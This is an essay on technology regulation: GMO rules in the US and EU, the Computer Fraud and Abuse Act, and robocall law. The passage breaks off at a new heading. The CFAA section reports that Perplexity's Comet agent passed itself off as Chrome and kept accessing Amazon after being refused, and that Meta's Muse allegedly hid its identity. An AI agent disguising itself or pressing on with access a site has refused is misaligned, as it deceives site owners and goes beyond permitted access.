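In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. A bacterium that takes up this *recombinant DNA* copies it every time it divides. Some of the scientists doing the work worried that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to discuss the danger. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories contained the organisms, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

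The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. The guidelines were conditions on grants rather than a statute, so the NIH could revise them as evidence came in. The feared outbreaks did not happen, and the agency relaxed the guidelines within a few years.

Crops were a harder problem because farmers plant them outdoors on purpose. The fear was now that an engineered plant would spread or pass its new genes to nearby plants, and that nobody could reverse this. The United States responded in 1987 by extending its rules on plant pests. The European Union passed special laws, the current one in 2001. Both used a *process-based* trigger, meaning that regulation depends on how the plant was made. Under a *product-based* trigger, it depends on the plant's characteristics.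 Suppose two tomato plants have the same DNA, but one got it from a natural mutation and the other from a laboratory. A product-based rule treats them alike, while a process-based rule may require a permit only for the laboratory plant.

### Pests, gene guns and weeds

In 1986 the White House science office published a plan for regulating biotechnology under existing laws. Part of the job went to the Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Its powers came from a 1912 law on plant quarantine and a 1957 law on plant pests, so it could control an engineered plant only by treating it as a possible pest. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), APHIS regulates an engineered organism if a plant pest supplied the new DNA, received it or carried it in, or if officials have reason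 to believe that the organism is a pest.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the rule covered most engineered plants at the time because most developers used material from a pest. The usual carrier was *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumors in plants by inserting some of its own DNA into their cells. Engineers replace the tumor-causing genes with the ones they want. The finished crop does not have the disease, but the rule still covered it, so the developer had to persuade APHIS that the plant was harmless.

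The use of a pest to make a plant was a weak proxy for the danger that the plant would behave like one. It worked mainly because nearly everyone used the same method, which relied on a bacterium that counted as a pest. A gene gun, which shoots tiny DNA-coated metal particles into plant cells, does the same job without the bacterium. If the DNA did not come from a pest either, the plant could fall outside the rule, even if it had the same new trait as a plant that needed a permit.

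The rule also had little to do with weeds. In 2000 Congress merged the old plant laws and widened the department's power over "noxious weeds", plants that damage crops, livestock, public health or the environment. APHIS kept a separate list of noxious weeds, but it listed whole species or varieties and did not distinguish engineered plants from ordinary ones, so it could not list an engineered version of a common grass without listing the common grass too.

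### Sixteen years to replace a rule

APHIS announced in 2004 that it might extend its rule on engineered plants to cover weeds, and the Agriculture Department's auditors urged it to do so in 2005. Then genes from engineered crops turned up in ordinary ones in several well-publicized cases, and in 2008 Congress told the agency to improve its record-keeping and its handling of unauthorized releases. The escape feared at Asilomar had partly happened, although the clearest victims were farmers whose buyers wanted crops without the new genes.

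APHIS proposed a new rule that year, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It tried again in January 2017, explaining that its existing definition of an engineered organism covered plants that posed no more risk than conventional ones, while plants made without a pest "may entirely escape regulation". The second proposal drew only 203 comments, but the agency withdrew it that November, citing worries about innovation and regulatory confusion.

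In May 2020 APHIS finally adopted a replacement, the SECURE rule, which moved toward a product-based trigger that depended on the plant's new trait and how the trait works. The rule exempted engineered plants that a conventional breeder could also have produced, and combinations of plant and trait that APHIS had already found safe. It did not include weeds.

A group of farm and food-safety organizations sued, and on December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato struck the rule down. He found two faults in the agency's reasoning.

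- *Weeds.* APHIS had spent more than a decade explaining why it needed to consider weeds. It then left them out and commented only that the existing weed rules had "functioned well over the years".
- *Conventional breeding.* APHIS had assumed that anything a conventional breeder could produce was an acceptable risk, relying on a 1989 study. A 2002 study by the National Academy of Sciences, which was also in the agency's files, had concluded that this assumption was not scientifically justified. The rule did not mention the conflict.

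The judge rejected several of the plaintiffs' other arguments. He held that Congress had not required APHIS to add weeds, and that the agency had properly explained its exemption for familiar combinations of plant and trait. He objected to missing explanations, so APHIS could in principle adopt much the same rule again with better reasons, though he doubted that it would.

The 1987 rule took effect again when the court struck down its 2020 replacement. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency restarted the old permits in January 2025, the simpler notification process in February and petitions for release from the rule in March. The judge let stand the decisions already made on at least 99 plants under the 2020 rule, because undoing them looked like "an invitation to chaos". The restored rule does not address weeds either, so the plaintiffs won a ruling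 on the agency's reasoning but not the control over weeds they had asked for.

APHIS could change its rule without an act of Congress, and it did so six times between 1988 and 2005, usually to make things easier for developers, but it kept the trigger each time. Unlike the NIH in the 1970s, the agency had to replace a rule that companies, farmers and environmental groups had built their plans around, and then defend each choice against its own earlier statements. This made a revision easy to lose in court, so the power to revise the rule was much less useful.

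In May 2026 the department conceded that its regulations do not clearly account for "substantial advances in biotechnology since the late 1980s". It asked the public whether to keep treating engineered organisms separately. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that APHIS had also planned to publish an interim rule that year.

### Europe's exemption for older methods

The European law, Directive 2001/18, defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or natural recombination. This definition applies whether or not a pest is involved. The fear behind the law, stated in its preamble, is that released organisms may reproduce, cross borders and do irreversible damage. The directive and its companion laws require a risk assessment and an authorization before anyone may sell a GMO,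 and monitoring, tracing and labeling afterward.

Taken literally, the definition would have covered many ordinary crops. Since the first half of the twentieth century, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause mutations, then grown the seeds and kept the few useful plants. Europeans had eaten the resulting crops for decades, so the directive exempts organisms made by *mutagenesis*, the deliberate causing of mutations. According to its preamble, the exemption is for methods with a long safety record.

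Gene editing came later. In CRISPR, the best-known method, a guide molecule leads a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. The cell repairs the cut but often makes a small mistake, such as losing a few *nucleotides*, the chemical letters that make up DNA, and this can be enough to switch off a gene. Breeders also cause mutations with radiation and chemicals, but these alter the DNA at random. A single treated plant can carry hundreds or thousands of new mutations, most of which the breeder never identifies. An edited plant may carry one intended mutation, although the cutting protein sometimes also cuts at unintended places that resemble the target.

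The directive's wording and date left open whether its exemption for "mutagenesis" covered gene editing. A French small farmers' union, Confédération Paysanne, and eight other associations challenged France's exemption for new mutation methods, and the French court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. On July 25, 2018, the Court ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long safety record that breeders had conventionally used in many applications. It reasoned that the newer methods might carry risks similar to those of moving genes between species, and that exempting them would defeat the directive's purpose.

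The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson told *Nature* of his gene-edited cabbage, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (reprinted on the law blog EU Law Analysis, 2018). Other scientists called the decision absurd. A plant with a thousand unknown random changes could be sold as an ordinary crop, while a plant with one known change needed full authorization.

The ruling also tied the exemption to a date by excluding methods that had appeared or mostly developed since the directive's adoption in 2001. A method from 2012 would therefore remain excluded even after thirty years of safe use. This part of the law was the most likely to become outdated.

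The laws were also hard to enforce for gene-edited crops. A laboratory can usually recognize a gene from another species, because the crop would not normally carry it. But if a natural mutation and an edit produce identical DNA, no test can distinguish them. An inspector checking imported grain could identify such an edited variety only if the seller had declared it in the paperwork.

In 2019 EU governments asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to study the matter. The Commission's study, published in April 2021, concluded that the directive was not fit for plants made by some of the newer methods. The harm done by the old rule is hard to measure because it consists mainly of crops that nobody developed or sold in Europe. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* lists crops with better resistance to drought, pests and disease among those already on sale elsewhere,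 but it gives no estimate of what European farmers lost.

### Twenty letters

The European Commission proposed the new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the national governments adopted it on June 17, 2026. It entered into force on July 16, 2026, but its main rules apply only from July 17, 2028, almost ten years after the Court's ruling. Until then, the old rules still cover edited plants.

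The regulation covers plants made by two methods. *Targeted mutagenesis* changes DNA at a chosen place. *Cisgenesis* inserts DNA that breeders could already have obtained by crossing, even if the cross is with a distant relative and needs laboratory help. This DNA is termed the "gene pool for conventional breeding" in the regulation. A plant with a gene from outside this pool, such as a bacterial gene, stays under the directive. Developers may use foreign DNA as a temporary tool, provided that none remains in the plant they release. Under the American rule, by contrast, using a pest as a tool is itself enough to trigger regulation.

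The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) then divides the plants into two categories. A Category 1 plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one, and no GMO rules apply to it. Every other plant is in Category 2 and still needs a risk assessment, an authorization, tracing and a GMO label. To reach Category 1, a plant must meet these criteria:

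- Each targeted change replaces or inserts no more than 20 nucleotides. Deletions can be any length.
- Each stretch of DNA that codes for a protein contains no more than three such changes. Changes in the parts that regulate genes do not count toward the three.
- Inserted DNA of any length must be a continuous sequence from the breeders' gene pool. It must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in that gene pool.
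- The plant has no more than 20 changes in total for each copy of its basic set of chromosomes.
- The developer did not intend the changes to make the plant tolerate a herbicide or produce a known insecticide.

The total number of changes a breeder may make depends on how many copies of the basic chromosome set the crop has. The limit is 40 for barley, which has two copies, 80 for the common potato, which has four, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

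Before a field trial, a developer sends the DNA data to one national authority, which has 30 working days to check them against the criteria. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the authority must decide within another 10 working days, so the process takes about eleven weeks. A developer who goes straight to market applies to the European Food Safety Authority instead, and the Commission decides.

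The table shows how the American and European rules treat some hypothetical plants. "No pest" means the developer did not use a plant pest as a source or carrier of DNA, and officials have no other reason to suspect the plant is a pest.

| Plant | US rule of 1987, now restored | EU directive after the 2018 ruling | EU rules from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial gene, carried in by *Agrobacterium* | Covered | Covered | Directive still applies |
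| Bacterial gene, gene gun, no pest | Outside | Covered | Directive still applies |
| Random changes from radiation | Outside | Exempt | Exempt |
| One edit of 5 nucleotides, no pest | Outside | Covered | Category 1 |
| One insertion of 25 nucleotides not found in the gene pool, no pest | Outside | Covered | Category 2 |
| One edit of 5 nucleotides for herbicide tolerance, no pest | Outside | Covered | Category 2 |

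The EU's rules now depend on both process and product. The method still decides whether the regulation applies, and the finished DNA then decides the category. Edited animals and microorganisms stay under the directive because, according to the regulation's preamble, scientists know less about them. A small edit that exempts a wheat plant from the GMO rules would therefore not exempt a yeast.

### Could the new numbers date?

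The size of a genetic change is a proxy for whether nature or a conventional breeder could have produced the plant. That is itself a proxy for whether the plant is as safe as other crops, and either proxy could be wrong.

The size of a genetic change is a poor guide to its effect. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and three nucleotides code for each one, so an insertion of 20 nucleotides can add at most six complete amino acids to a protein. But deleting a single nucleotide can change how the cell reads the rest of the gene and disable it. A deletion of 10,000 nucleotides also qualifies for Category 1, while an insertion of 21 that do not come from the gene pool does not. The regulation justifies the limits as a description of what breeding and natural mutation commonly produce, and they make more sense on that basis than as a measure of effect.

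A test based on whether a genetic change could occur naturally suits individual changes better than combinations. Suppose one seedling in a million from irradiated seed has a particular useful mutation. A breeder who wanted three such mutations in the same plant would need about 10¹⁸ seedlings to get them all at once by chance. In practice the breeder would find them separately and combine them by crossing, which takes years. Combining 40 chosen changes in barley this way would take far more work than any breeder is likely to attempt, whereas gene editing might make many of them together. Each change could occur naturally, but it is a stretch to claim that the whole set could. As editing many genes at once becomes routine, the test is most likely to become under-inclusive in its treatment of combinations.

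The breeding industry, by contrast, worries that Category 1 excludes too much. *EU NGT Regulation*, in the trade magazine Seed World, calls the category a fast lane that "may be rather narrow" and gives the 20-nucleotide limit on insertions as one reason. If researchers find that longer insertions often occur in nature, the limit will exclude plants whose changes could have arisen naturally.

Judge Donato faulted APHIS for not defending the second proxy, which treats conventional breeding as a sign of safety. The EU's lawmakers rely on it too. They write in the preamble that Category 1 plants are equivalent to conventional ones and that "their risks are comparable". This compares two kinds of plant without establishing that either is safe. In the American case, APHIS pointed out that the same 2002 study had found "no new categories of risk" in genetic engineering compared with conventional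 breeding. The doubts the study raised about conventional crops may be a better reason to examine some of those crops than to single out edited ones.

Lawmakers excluded herbicide-tolerant plants from Category 1 because careless use of them can lead to resistant weeds or heavier spraying. According to the preamble, this can happen whatever the breeding method. Yet the regulation does not cover a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance, so even this criterion, which is based on the plant's traits, applies only to plants already covered because of how they were bred.

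The Commission can amend the numerical criteria to keep up with science, without a new law. It must first publish a report with a literature review, showing that the old criteria no longer match what occurs in nature or conventional breeding and that plants meeting the new ones would still carry similar risks. Parliament or the national governments can then block the change within two months, or four if they extend the period. This is much better than a table that ends at 10,000 tons, though it may prove slow if every amendment becomes a political fight over GMOs. Changing the two excluded traits still requires a new law.

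The Commission must publish its first report three to seven years after the first decision under the new rules, and carry out a wider evaluation of the regulation two to three years after that. If the first decision comes in 2028, the evaluation will be due between 2033 and 2038.

### The case for the old law

Critics of the new regulation deny that the old one was a misfit. European Coordination Via Campesina, a small farmers' organization, called the European Court of Justice's 2018 ruling a "historic victory for peasants and citizens" in *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018). France's government also welcomed the ruling for respecting the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to restrict something before they have proof that it is harmful, according to Agence Europe's *French government welcomes European Court of Justice's clarification of status*.

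On this view, the drafters expected new methods to appear and deliberately put the burden of proof on them. They exempted methods with a long record, which gene editing did not have in 2018. The directive did not ban edited plants but required someone to examine them first. The 2002 American study supports this process-based approach, concluding that the use of genetic engineering is a "useful and justifiable regulatory trigger" because nobody can tell which plants are harmless without at least an initial examination.

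The critics are right about the directive's purpose, and their reading explains the Court's decision better than calling it "absurd" does. But their argument is weaker as a case for keeping the rule forever. Reviewing new methods at first makes sense if regulators can later ease the requirement for those that turn out well, as the NIH did with its guidelines. The Court's reading left no way for a newer method to qualify for the exemption.

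The critics' objections to what replaced it are stronger. Consumer groups raised concerns before the vote, Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on ‘more innovative plant breeding’* (2026) reports, and the text shows what Category 1 takes away:

- *Risk checks.* The preamble states that verification "does not involve any risk assessment". Officials check the DNA against the criteria and the developer's evidence about the intended traits, and do not ask whether the plant is safe to eat or likely to spread. General food and seed law still applies, including emergency powers and a safety assessment for foods whose composition has changed significantly.
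- *Labels.* Seed must carry the mark "NGT-1" and an identification number, and a public database will list every approved plant. Flour, bread or vegetables from those plants need no such label.
- *Choice.* National governments can forbid farmers to grow GMOs, including Category 2 plants, but lose that power over Category 1. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) notes that the parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary objected that the proposal breached subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where its members cannot do the job well enough themselves.

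Dropping the risk assessment is the easiest of these to defend for a plant with one or two small changes, since Europe has never required one for plants with many random changes. It is harder to defend for a plant with dozens of changes to different genes, which the regulation allows. A lower limit for the automatic exemption, with a short safety review for plants above it, would have partly answered this objection without returning to the full GMO procedure.

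Supporters can answer the complaint about labels by saying that no test could confirm them when the DNA is identical. That is true, but the same problem exists with organic food, where shoppers rely on inspections and records along the supply chain. The regulation already relies on records for seed. Lawmakers could have extended them to food, at a cost to the millers and grocers who mix crops from many farms.

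Organic growers may not use Category 1 plants, but accidental or unavoidable traces will not put them in breach of the organic rules. This protects farmers from losing organic certification because of a neighbor's pollen. It protects customers who buy organic food to avoid edited plants less well, because laboratory tests may be unable to show whether the food contains any.

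## Two laws on computer intrusion and automated calls

A number in a law can become outdated as machines improve, as the 10,000-ton lifeboat table and the 40-bit encryption limit did. Ordinary words tend to last longer. The main American law against hacking makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", a phrase Congress adopted in 1984. The phrase still applies to computers that nobody had imagined then, but courts and prosecutors have argued for decades about what it forbids. A 1991 law on automated phone calls contains both technical and ordinary wording. Its technical definition of a dialing machine fits little of the equipment that callers now use. It also restricts calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", which regulators applied to AI-cloned voices more than thirty years later.

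### The film and the hearings

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager has his computer dial phone numbers until another computer answers. He gets into an American military computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to MEL Magazine, President Reagan saw the film and on June 8 asked a room of officials and members of Congress, "Could something like this really happen?" The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* reports that General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, returned a week later and said yes. Both accounts rely on a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

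A 1983 congressional hearing on computer security opened with a clip from the film *WarGames*, according to an account quoted in Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*. Congress also heard that year about the 414s, young Milwaukee hackers who had named themselves after their area code. *Attacks on computers*, a conference paper from the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, counts six House bills on computer crime in that session. The House committee's report on the original computer crime bill called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial into other machines, according to the encyclopedia article *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*.

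Work on the legislation began before the film. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on an earlier bill in September 1982, nine months before the release. But the film and the 414s gave Congress a vivid picture of the criminal as an outsider who dials in. Dishonest or disgruntled employees who already had access were a far greater risk at the time.

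By 1984 the House and the administration were competing to write a computer crime law. In *Computer Crime Legislation*, a White House memo, John Roberts (1984), now Chief Justice, reported that Congressman William Hughes would take up his own bill on April 26 unless the administration submitted one first. The Act that passed that October made it a crime to access a computer without authorization and obtain classified information or bank customers' records, or to tamper with a federal computer. The Senate Judiciary Committee later described the Act's purpose as giving "a clear statement of proscribed activity" to the police, computer owners and would-be criminals. Congress expanded the Act in 1986 as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

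### Who gives permission

In 1984 most computers worth breaking into belonged to institutions, such as government offices and banks, that gave accounts to particular people. An outsider who got in had usually guessed or stolen a password. A jury could decide whether someone had authorization by asking whether he had an account. Congress did not define "without authorization," and probably saw no need to.

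The loose wording was useful at first. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that spread across the early internet and crippled about 6,000 computers. A jury convicted him under the 1986 Act. Older laws against damaging property probably would not have covered what he did.

In 1996 Congress extended the Act to any computer used in interstate commerce or communication, which came to include nearly everything on the internet. Unlike a bank's mainframe, a public website sends its pages to anyone who asks, usually without a password, and its owner sets conditions in terms of service that few visitors read. A visitor who breaks one of those conditions could arguably be accessing the site without authorization. Offices had a similar problem once employees had passwords and employers had policies against personal use.

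### Breaking a website's rules

In 2008 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles tried Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a fake profile of a teenage boy on the social network MySpace. A 13-year-old neighbor had killed herself after receiving cruel messages from the account. Missouri prosecutors had found no state crime to charge, so the federal case relied on Drew's violation of MySpace's terms of service, which required truthful registration details. A jury convicted her of misdemeanors. The judge threw out the verdict in 2009, reasoning that a law that let website owners define crimes would not give people fair warning.

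Appeals courts then disagreed about employees who misused data they had permission to see. The CFAA also punishes someone who "exceeds authorized access", and several courts applied those words to such employees. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that reading because it could make criminals of people who shop or play games on an office computer. For the next nine years, the same misuse of an employer's database could be a federal crime in Georgia but not in California.

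The Supreme Court settled that question in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The Court ruled for him, six to three. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from files or databases that are off limits to them, not by looking at permitted information for a bad reason.

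The drafting history gave the majority some support. The 1984 Act covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, but Congress removed the reference to purpose in 1986. The Court did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can put information off limits, or whether a contract or workplace policy can do so too.

That uncertainty had caused harm long before 2021. In 2011 prosecutors in Boston charged the programmer Aaron Swartz under the CFAA for downloading millions of academic articles through a university network. The network was open to visitors, but he had evaded attempts to block his computer. He killed himself in January 2013, before the trial. A bill named after him would have removed terms-of-service violations from the Act, but Congress did not pass it.

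### Shared passwords and public pages

Companies can also sue under the CFAA, and websites have used it against businesses that collect data from their pages. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given their Facebook passwords to a company that gathered their social media accounts in one place, and the company kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the Ninth Circuit's decision as holding that a website owner can revoke a company's access even when users have shared their passwords with it, and that continued access after a cease-and-desist letter violates the Act.

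The Ninth Circuit treated public pages differently. The data company hiQ copied profiles that LinkedIn members had made public, and LinkedIn objected. In 2022 the court held that *scraping*, or copying web pages automatically, was not access without authorization when the pages were public. But the lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

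### An AI agent goes shopping

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as finding a product and ordering it. The AI company Perplexity put one in its web browser, Comet. Suppose a user asks Comet to find a kettle on Amazon. According to Ropes & Gray, the process works like this:

1. The agent takes a screenshot of the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. The servers analyze the picture and send back instructions about where to go next.
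3. The browser on the user's own computer follows them and exchanges data with Amazon.

Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Comet had been passing itself off as Google Chrome and that the company had refused to make its agent identify itself in Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon, but courts put the order on hold during the appeal, so it never took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

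As in *Power Ventures*, the users had allowed the company's access, the website had refused it, and the company had continued anyway. At the June hearing, one appeals judge suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key to Amazon's computers. Another remarked that the law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia, a stock market site. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Perplexity called Amazon's theory an "alarming expansion" of a law against "breaking and entering".

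On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person, so the agent, as a tool, cannot access anything in the legal sense. Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user was the one who accessed the site. The judges also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

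EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called this a rare commonsense reading of the law. MLex (2026) quotes Amazon's objection that the ruling weakens owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems. Amazon has a point about risk, because an agent that misreads a page could buy the wrong thing many times, and a store can prepare for this better if it knows which visitors are agents. But using a law written to punish hackers is a harsh way to make software identify itself.

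The ruling's main weakness is that it depends on where the browser runs. If the same user sent the same request to an agent running on Perplexity's servers, those servers would contact Amazon directly, and the case would look much more like *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray warns developers that such a design might lead to a different result. Yet the user's wishes, Amazon's objection and the effect on the store would be the same. The browser's location has become a new proxy for intrusion, and the engineers who design the agents choose it.

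Users' legal position is also unclear. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision, but the law professor Eric Goldman, who added comments to the article, asked whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against users instead. If users are the ones accessing the site, and its terms forbid agents, the question *Van Buren* left open matters to them. The judges said their ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Goldman worries that websites will respond with more contractual restrictions, which people could violate without knowing.

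On September 10, the court denied Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a revised complaint that relied more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on facts about those servers, so the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it.

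That same week, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a pop-up telling shoppers that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions of use. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant could not see passwords.

### A definition of a machine

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) became law on December 20, 1991, in response to public anger about telemarketing. Its sponsor, Senator Ernest Hollings, called computerized calls "the scourge of modern civilization". Some calling machines generated phone numbers and dialed them, as the boy's computer does in *WarGames*. A machine that dialed every number in order would reach hospitals and emergency lines, and could tie up all the lines of a business with consecutive numbers.

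Congress defined an *autodialer* as a machine that can store or produce phone numbers with "a random or sequential number generator" and then call them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Nobody may use an autodialer to call a mobile phone without the owner's consent, except in an emergency. People who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly.

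Companies later had lists of customers, so they had little reason to dial made-up numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, tried in 2015 to extend the definition of an autodialer to cover equipment that could be modified to dial at random. A federal appeals court rejected this reading in 2018 because it seemed to make every smartphone an autodialer.

The Supreme Court took up the definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid, who had never had a Facebook account, received texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to one. Facebook's system sent these alerts to stored phone numbers. Duguid argued that the number generator requirement applied only to equipment that "produces" numbers, so a system that "stores" and dials them would count without one. The justices unanimously ruled for Facebook, holding that the equipment must use a number generator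 in either case. The Court said that Duguid's reading would take a "chainsaw" to a problem for which Congress had chosen a scalpel, a phrase that judges still repeat. TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing* (2026) describes a court using the phrase to dismiss a suit by a man who had himself started the text conversation with the airline.

The decision followed the statute's wording closely, and it left the definition of an autodialer much too narrow. A company can text a million people from a purchased list without using what the law counts as an autodialer, though the texts are just as much of a nuisance to the people who receive them. The National Consumer Law Center says that the right to sue over autodialed calls now applies far less to text messages.

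Another part of the Act still generally bars advertisers from calling numbers on the national Do Not Call list, whatever equipment they use. But Hogan Lovells' *District Courts Increasingly Divided on Whether the TCPA Allows Do-Not-Call Claims* reports that some judges no longer let people sue over texts to those numbers, because that part mentions only a "telephone call". In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, interpreting the same Act, held that texts are calls.

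The narrow definition only partly explains why Americans still received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 per person. Some of those calls are legal, such as pharmacy reminders, and many of the illegal ones come from abroad. The Congressional Research Service also notes that callers rarely pay their fines. In 2023 the government collected none of the penalties that the FCC imposed that year.

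### A voice nobody recorded

The same sentence of the Act that restricts autodialers also restricts calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Those words were probably aimed at taped sales messages and crude synthetic speech. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI-generated voice that sounded like President Biden's. The next month the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Act, according to Cooley's *FCC* (2024), a law firm's summary. Callers who use them therefore need the same consent as callers who play a recording.

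The ruling covers voices that imitate a real person and voices that a computer invents. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024), the FCC also confirmed that the restriction applies when a live agent picks which recorded clips to play. The agency issued the ruling in only weeks, without a new act of Congress. However, the best-known penalty came under different rules, those for verifying caller ID, when Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million after carrying spoofed calls with cloned voices.

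The FCC's reading still stands, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretations of the Act. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges to the FCC's ruling on AI voices, since a defendant could argue that a copy of a real person's voice is not artificial.

Courts have already used their new freedom to reject another FCC rule. The FCC had required written consent for automated sales calls, but the Act requires only "prior express consent". In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that spoken consent is enough, as Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* explains. A federal court in Maryland agreed in March.

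The FCC's position on AI voices is likely to do better, because it depends less on deference to the agency. A computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it sounds like a real person. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) likewise argues that companies still need consent for AI calls. An AI that holds a conversation may be a harder case. For home landlines, the Act restricts artificial voices used "to deliver a message", and a caller might argue that answering questions is not delivering a message.

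The wording also has limits. In the January 2026 case about texts, the Ninth Circuit held that a text with a video attached was not a call using a prerecorded voice when the recipient had to press play, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026).

### Broad words and narrow ones

In the TCPA, "artificial voice" has lasted better than the autodialer definition because it describes what a person hears on answering the phone, which changed little when the technology behind it did. The autodialer definition describes how a machine gets its numbers, and callers could change that without changing anything for the people they called. Drafters who want a law to last can therefore choose words that describe a technology's effect on people, even fairly specific words.

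"Without authorization" is broader than either, and Congress has never had to replace it. But its breadth has hurt defendants and people who could not tell whether they were breaking the law. Drew won only after a trial and a conviction, and Van Buren's case took years to reach the Supreme Court. Most people who receive a threatening letter under the CFAA cannot afford to find out in court whether the sender is right, so they presumably stop what they are doing, even if it is lawful.

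Narrow wording also does harm, because it leaves some people receiving unwanted texts. That harm is usually smaller than the harm from broad wording, because a nuisance is less serious than a criminal conviction and Congress can still add a rule for the technology it missed. Broad wording is easier to defend in a civil law, where a mistaken reading costs money, than in a criminal one. The general laws that Dickinson favors, such as negligence and defamation, are mostly civil. The CFAA attaches both civil and criminal penalties to the same words, so a judge who reads them broadly to help a company protect its website also expands what counts as a crime.

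Courts have dealt with this by reading the criminal law more and more narrowly. They narrowed "exceeds authorized access" in 2012 and 2021, and "accesses" in 2026, without any change to the statute's wording. This protects people from prosecution, but it takes decades, and each ruling decides only one set of facts. In the Perplexity case, the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI."

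Congress could decide such questions in advance. One pending House bill, H.R. 334, would expressly apply the robocall standards to messages generated with AI. Another, H.R. 1027, would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human. A clear statute would protect the FCC's reading from judges who disagree with it. But if the drafters define AI by how today's systems work, callers may later find a way around the definition, as they did with the older law's number-generator wording.

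## How sunset clauses have performed

Congress has never rewritten the 1991 definition of an autodialer, although few callers still use the kind of machine it describes. The law has no expiry date, so the definition stays in force unless Congress changes it. A law with a sunset clause expires unless Congress renews it, so its supporters, rather than its critics, have to find the votes.

Suppose the House wants to keep a law unchanged and the Senate wants to keep it but fix a flaw. If they can't agree, an ordinary law stays in force unchanged, as the House wanted. A law with a sunset clause expires, which neither chamber wanted, so the House has a reason to accept the fix. But a law that most legislators support can also expire because of a dispute about something else.

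### Romano's proposal

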